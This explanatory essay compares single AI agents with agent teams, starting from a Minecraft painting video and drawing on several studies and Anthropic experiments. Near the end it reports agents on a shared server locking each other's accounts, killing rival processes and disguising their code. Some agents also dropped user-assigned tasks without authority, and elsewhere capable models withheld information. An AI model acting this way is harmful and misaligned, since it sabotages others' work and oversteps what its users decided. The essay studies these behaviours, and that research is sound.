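Shared files let every bot read information that a paired conversation in Mindcraft would pass to only one other bot. In the earlier example of the riverside shelter, Cedar never heard about the move. If Ash had written "moved to the hill" in a shared plan, Cedar could have read it at any time, and so could a fourth or fifth bot. But Cedar would still have had to reopen the file before laying the floor, whereas a Mindcraft message goes straight into the receiving bot's prompt.

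Agents sharing files can also erase each other's work by saving an outdated copy, which the Minecraft server prevents. Suppose two agents open plan.txt. One adds a bridge and saves the file. The other, still working from the older copy, adds a harbour and saves, which erases the bridge. The same can happen to the picture if each agent draws on its own copy and saves the result. A Minecraft bot can knock down a wall, but it changes the world block by block, so it can't accidentally restore an old version of the entire map. Programmers usually deal with this problem using version control, software that keeps every version and flags conflicting edits.

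An agent that finds half a tower in the picture can guess that another agent is working there, much as termites build by responding to the mud other termites have left. But the agent can't tell from the picture whether the tower is finished or what the blank space beside it is for.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Robinson contrasts this image with the agents he had just watched. His argument goes roughly like this:

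1. The image supposes that many capable agents, put together, add up to something much more capable.
2. Several Claude agents, each fairly capable alone, stumbled when they had to make one picture.
3. So having many capable agents isn't enough to produce collective intelligence.

The conclusion follows, because one failure is enough to refute the idea that capable agents always form a capable team. It is a weaker objection to Amodei, who was writing about future models that would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He also described millions of copies working on unrelated tasks as well as together, and a thousand copies that each work on a different disease would not need to coordinate through a shared file like plan.txt.

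Perhaps Claude in mid-2025 just wasn't good at painting large cities, whether alone or in a team. In the village video, Emergent Garden had already shown later builds spoiling earlier ones, which can happen with a single model working alone. Comparing the team with one agent given the same total amount of computation would show whether the team was the problem.

### One agent or several on the same budget

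Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, made that comparison on six sets of tasks. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and changed only the model and the way the agents were organised. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In the second, a central planner directed the agents. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined central planning with debate. They tested 260 combinations in all, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

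*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by the same researchers, gives the detailed scores. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for a team with a central planner.

| Task | Single agent | Team with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Computer administration and similar terminal work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
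| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Minecraft crafting plans | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Averaged across all tasks and kinds of team, the relative effect of using a team was −0.3%, so Robinson is right that adding agents doesn't reliably help. But that average includes both a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft crafting.

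The crafting tasks come from PlanCraft, which tests planning with Minecraft recipes. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages about them used up the budget. In finance, separate agents could read the news, go through company filings and look at operations, giving the planner three useful reports to combine.

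Unlike bots on a PlanCraft team, those on a MineCollab team start with different items and have to trade. The city picture seems closer to the finance tasks, because agents can paint separate districts at the same time, as long as the roads meet at the edges and the styles roughly match. If so, the task suited a team fairly well, and Robinson's agents might have done better if one agent had assigned the districts.

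### Does a better model make the team unnecessary?

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further cases, each pairing one model with either the bug-fixing or the terminal tasks.

The 45% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. It makes the effect of adding agents proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*, where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is exactly right, the effect could reach zero anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

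When Kim and colleagues accounted for the dependence between results on the same benchmark, the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score was still positively linked to the overall score, but this may mean little more than that some tasks are easier for single agents and teams alike. Some results in the table also fit the rule badly. Single agents did almost equally well at terminal work and financial analysis, yet the planner cut the score by a fifth on terminal work and raised it by four-fifths on financial analysis. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how good the single agent is. In the published paper, the researchers call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

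*PACE* (2026), a later study of the same question, cautions that percentage gains aren't comparable at different starting points, because an agent that succeeds 35% of the time could nearly triple its score, while one at 63% can improve by at most 59%. It also cautions that if a team gets any extra computing, weak agents may improve because of the computing rather than the collaboration. This may affect the 2026 results. The preprint reports that the teams had a matched reasoning budget, but also that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as teams with a planner. (A token is a chunk of text, and companies charge for models by the token.) Some of the teams' messages seem to have fallen outside the budget, in which case the comparison favored the teams.

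The rule also predicts that teams help when a single agent is weak. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested this on customer service, where agents follow a written policy and the customer reveals information bit by bit. The single agent did better at every level of capability, at a fraction of the cost. Only two of the test conditions were clearly below 45%, so this isn't a decisive refutation. The team was also badly set up. Its planner couldn't see the specifications of the tools it was giving orders about, and under a strict check, the agent with the tools carried out only 25% of the planner's orders to change records as issued.

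### Larger teams of Claude agents

Robinson's agents were all copies of Claude, as were the agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of Anthropic experiments from August 2026. One experiment compared a team of 45 agents with agents working separately to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team members shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while each separate agent had its own assigned section of code.

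With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). But about half of the team's flaws were in places where the separate agents had no instructions to look. Without those, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

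This is a counterexample to a strong reading of Robinson's argument. The 45 agents had identical prompts and no assigned roles, yet they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The result is weaker evidence about the city, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage another agent's work. It would also be useful to know how separate agents would do if they could search anywhere.

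Another experiment was much more like painting a city. Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game in 12 hours. The parts had to fit together, and the agents used version control to submit their changes to a shared code repository. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were baffling.

The models had different problems working together. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, but few made it into the game, often because the changes clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Coordination clearly improved across models, but this didn't produce a good game. Anthropic partly attributes this to poor taste, an individual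 weakness that better teamwork wouldn't fix.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at once, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents free to make anything impressive mostly chose one of two programming projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. This similarity is a better objection to the "country of geniuses" than a messy picture is, because several copies of Claude given the same blank canvas may all start with the same tower, whereas a human country has people who would start in different places.

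### What better models and better organisation change

Anthropic also tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most Claude models, groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time.

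For most of these models, four agents together made worse decisions than one well-informed agent, as Robinson would expect. The jump with Mythos 5 suggests that this is partly a limitation of particular models, and that his 2025 observation may not apply to later ones.

Greater capability doesn't always help, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* told groups of agents to maximise their joint revenue, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Two remedies helped these older models. An explicit procedure for sharing roughly doubled the results of those that tried to cooperate but did it badly, and a small reward for sharing helped those that withheld information.

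In Anthropic's game experiment, by contrast, it made little difference whether agents formed their own teams, had prescribed roles or took orders from a "CEO". The two results come from very different tasks, but I think rules about passing on information look more promising than job titles. Jian and colleagues' finding that limiting messages between Mindcraft bots raised construction scores also supports this.

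The best Minecraft evidence against a pessimistic view of teams is the Ender Dragon run by Faldor and colleagues, whose agents could message each other and share memory. All four contributed a similar amount, between 646 and 735 programs each. They reached the dragon's dimension after about thirteen and a half hours, then spent another thirteen destroying its crystals. Robinson's agents in 2025 struggled with a far shorter job. But killing the dragon is a clearer goal than making a painting, with an unmistakable sign of success, and one victory doesn't show that four agents were better than one.

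### Cost and deployment

Robinson's video also discusses cost. He used Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and their prices and usage limits determine how much exploring a person can do. A team costs more to run because every agent has to read the plan, the picture and what the others have written. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7.2 turns for a single agent and 27.7 for a team with a planner. Extrapolating from their results, they expect about 69 turns with six agents and 157 with ten.

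Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on what the team produces. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* puts the token cost of the dragon run at an estimated $520, or $130 per agent, which is cheap for a research result but a lot to spend on an evening's entertainment.

The command-line agents in Robinson's video run inside controlled environments, which limit what they can reach on a person's computer but don't protect the agents' work from each other. Anthropic showed how badly agents can disrupt each other's work by putting three copies of the same model on one server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

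The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had locked the others out first.

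No team could have satisfied all three instructions, so this wasn't a test of whether agents get more done together when they share a goal, as Robinson's agents did. The users may not have wanted a truce either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages and the losers dropped their assignments, but that decision belonged to the users. Some agents did ask for a human to step in. A person deploying several agents could avoid much of the conflict by giving each one a separate copy of the program and choosing between the finished versions.
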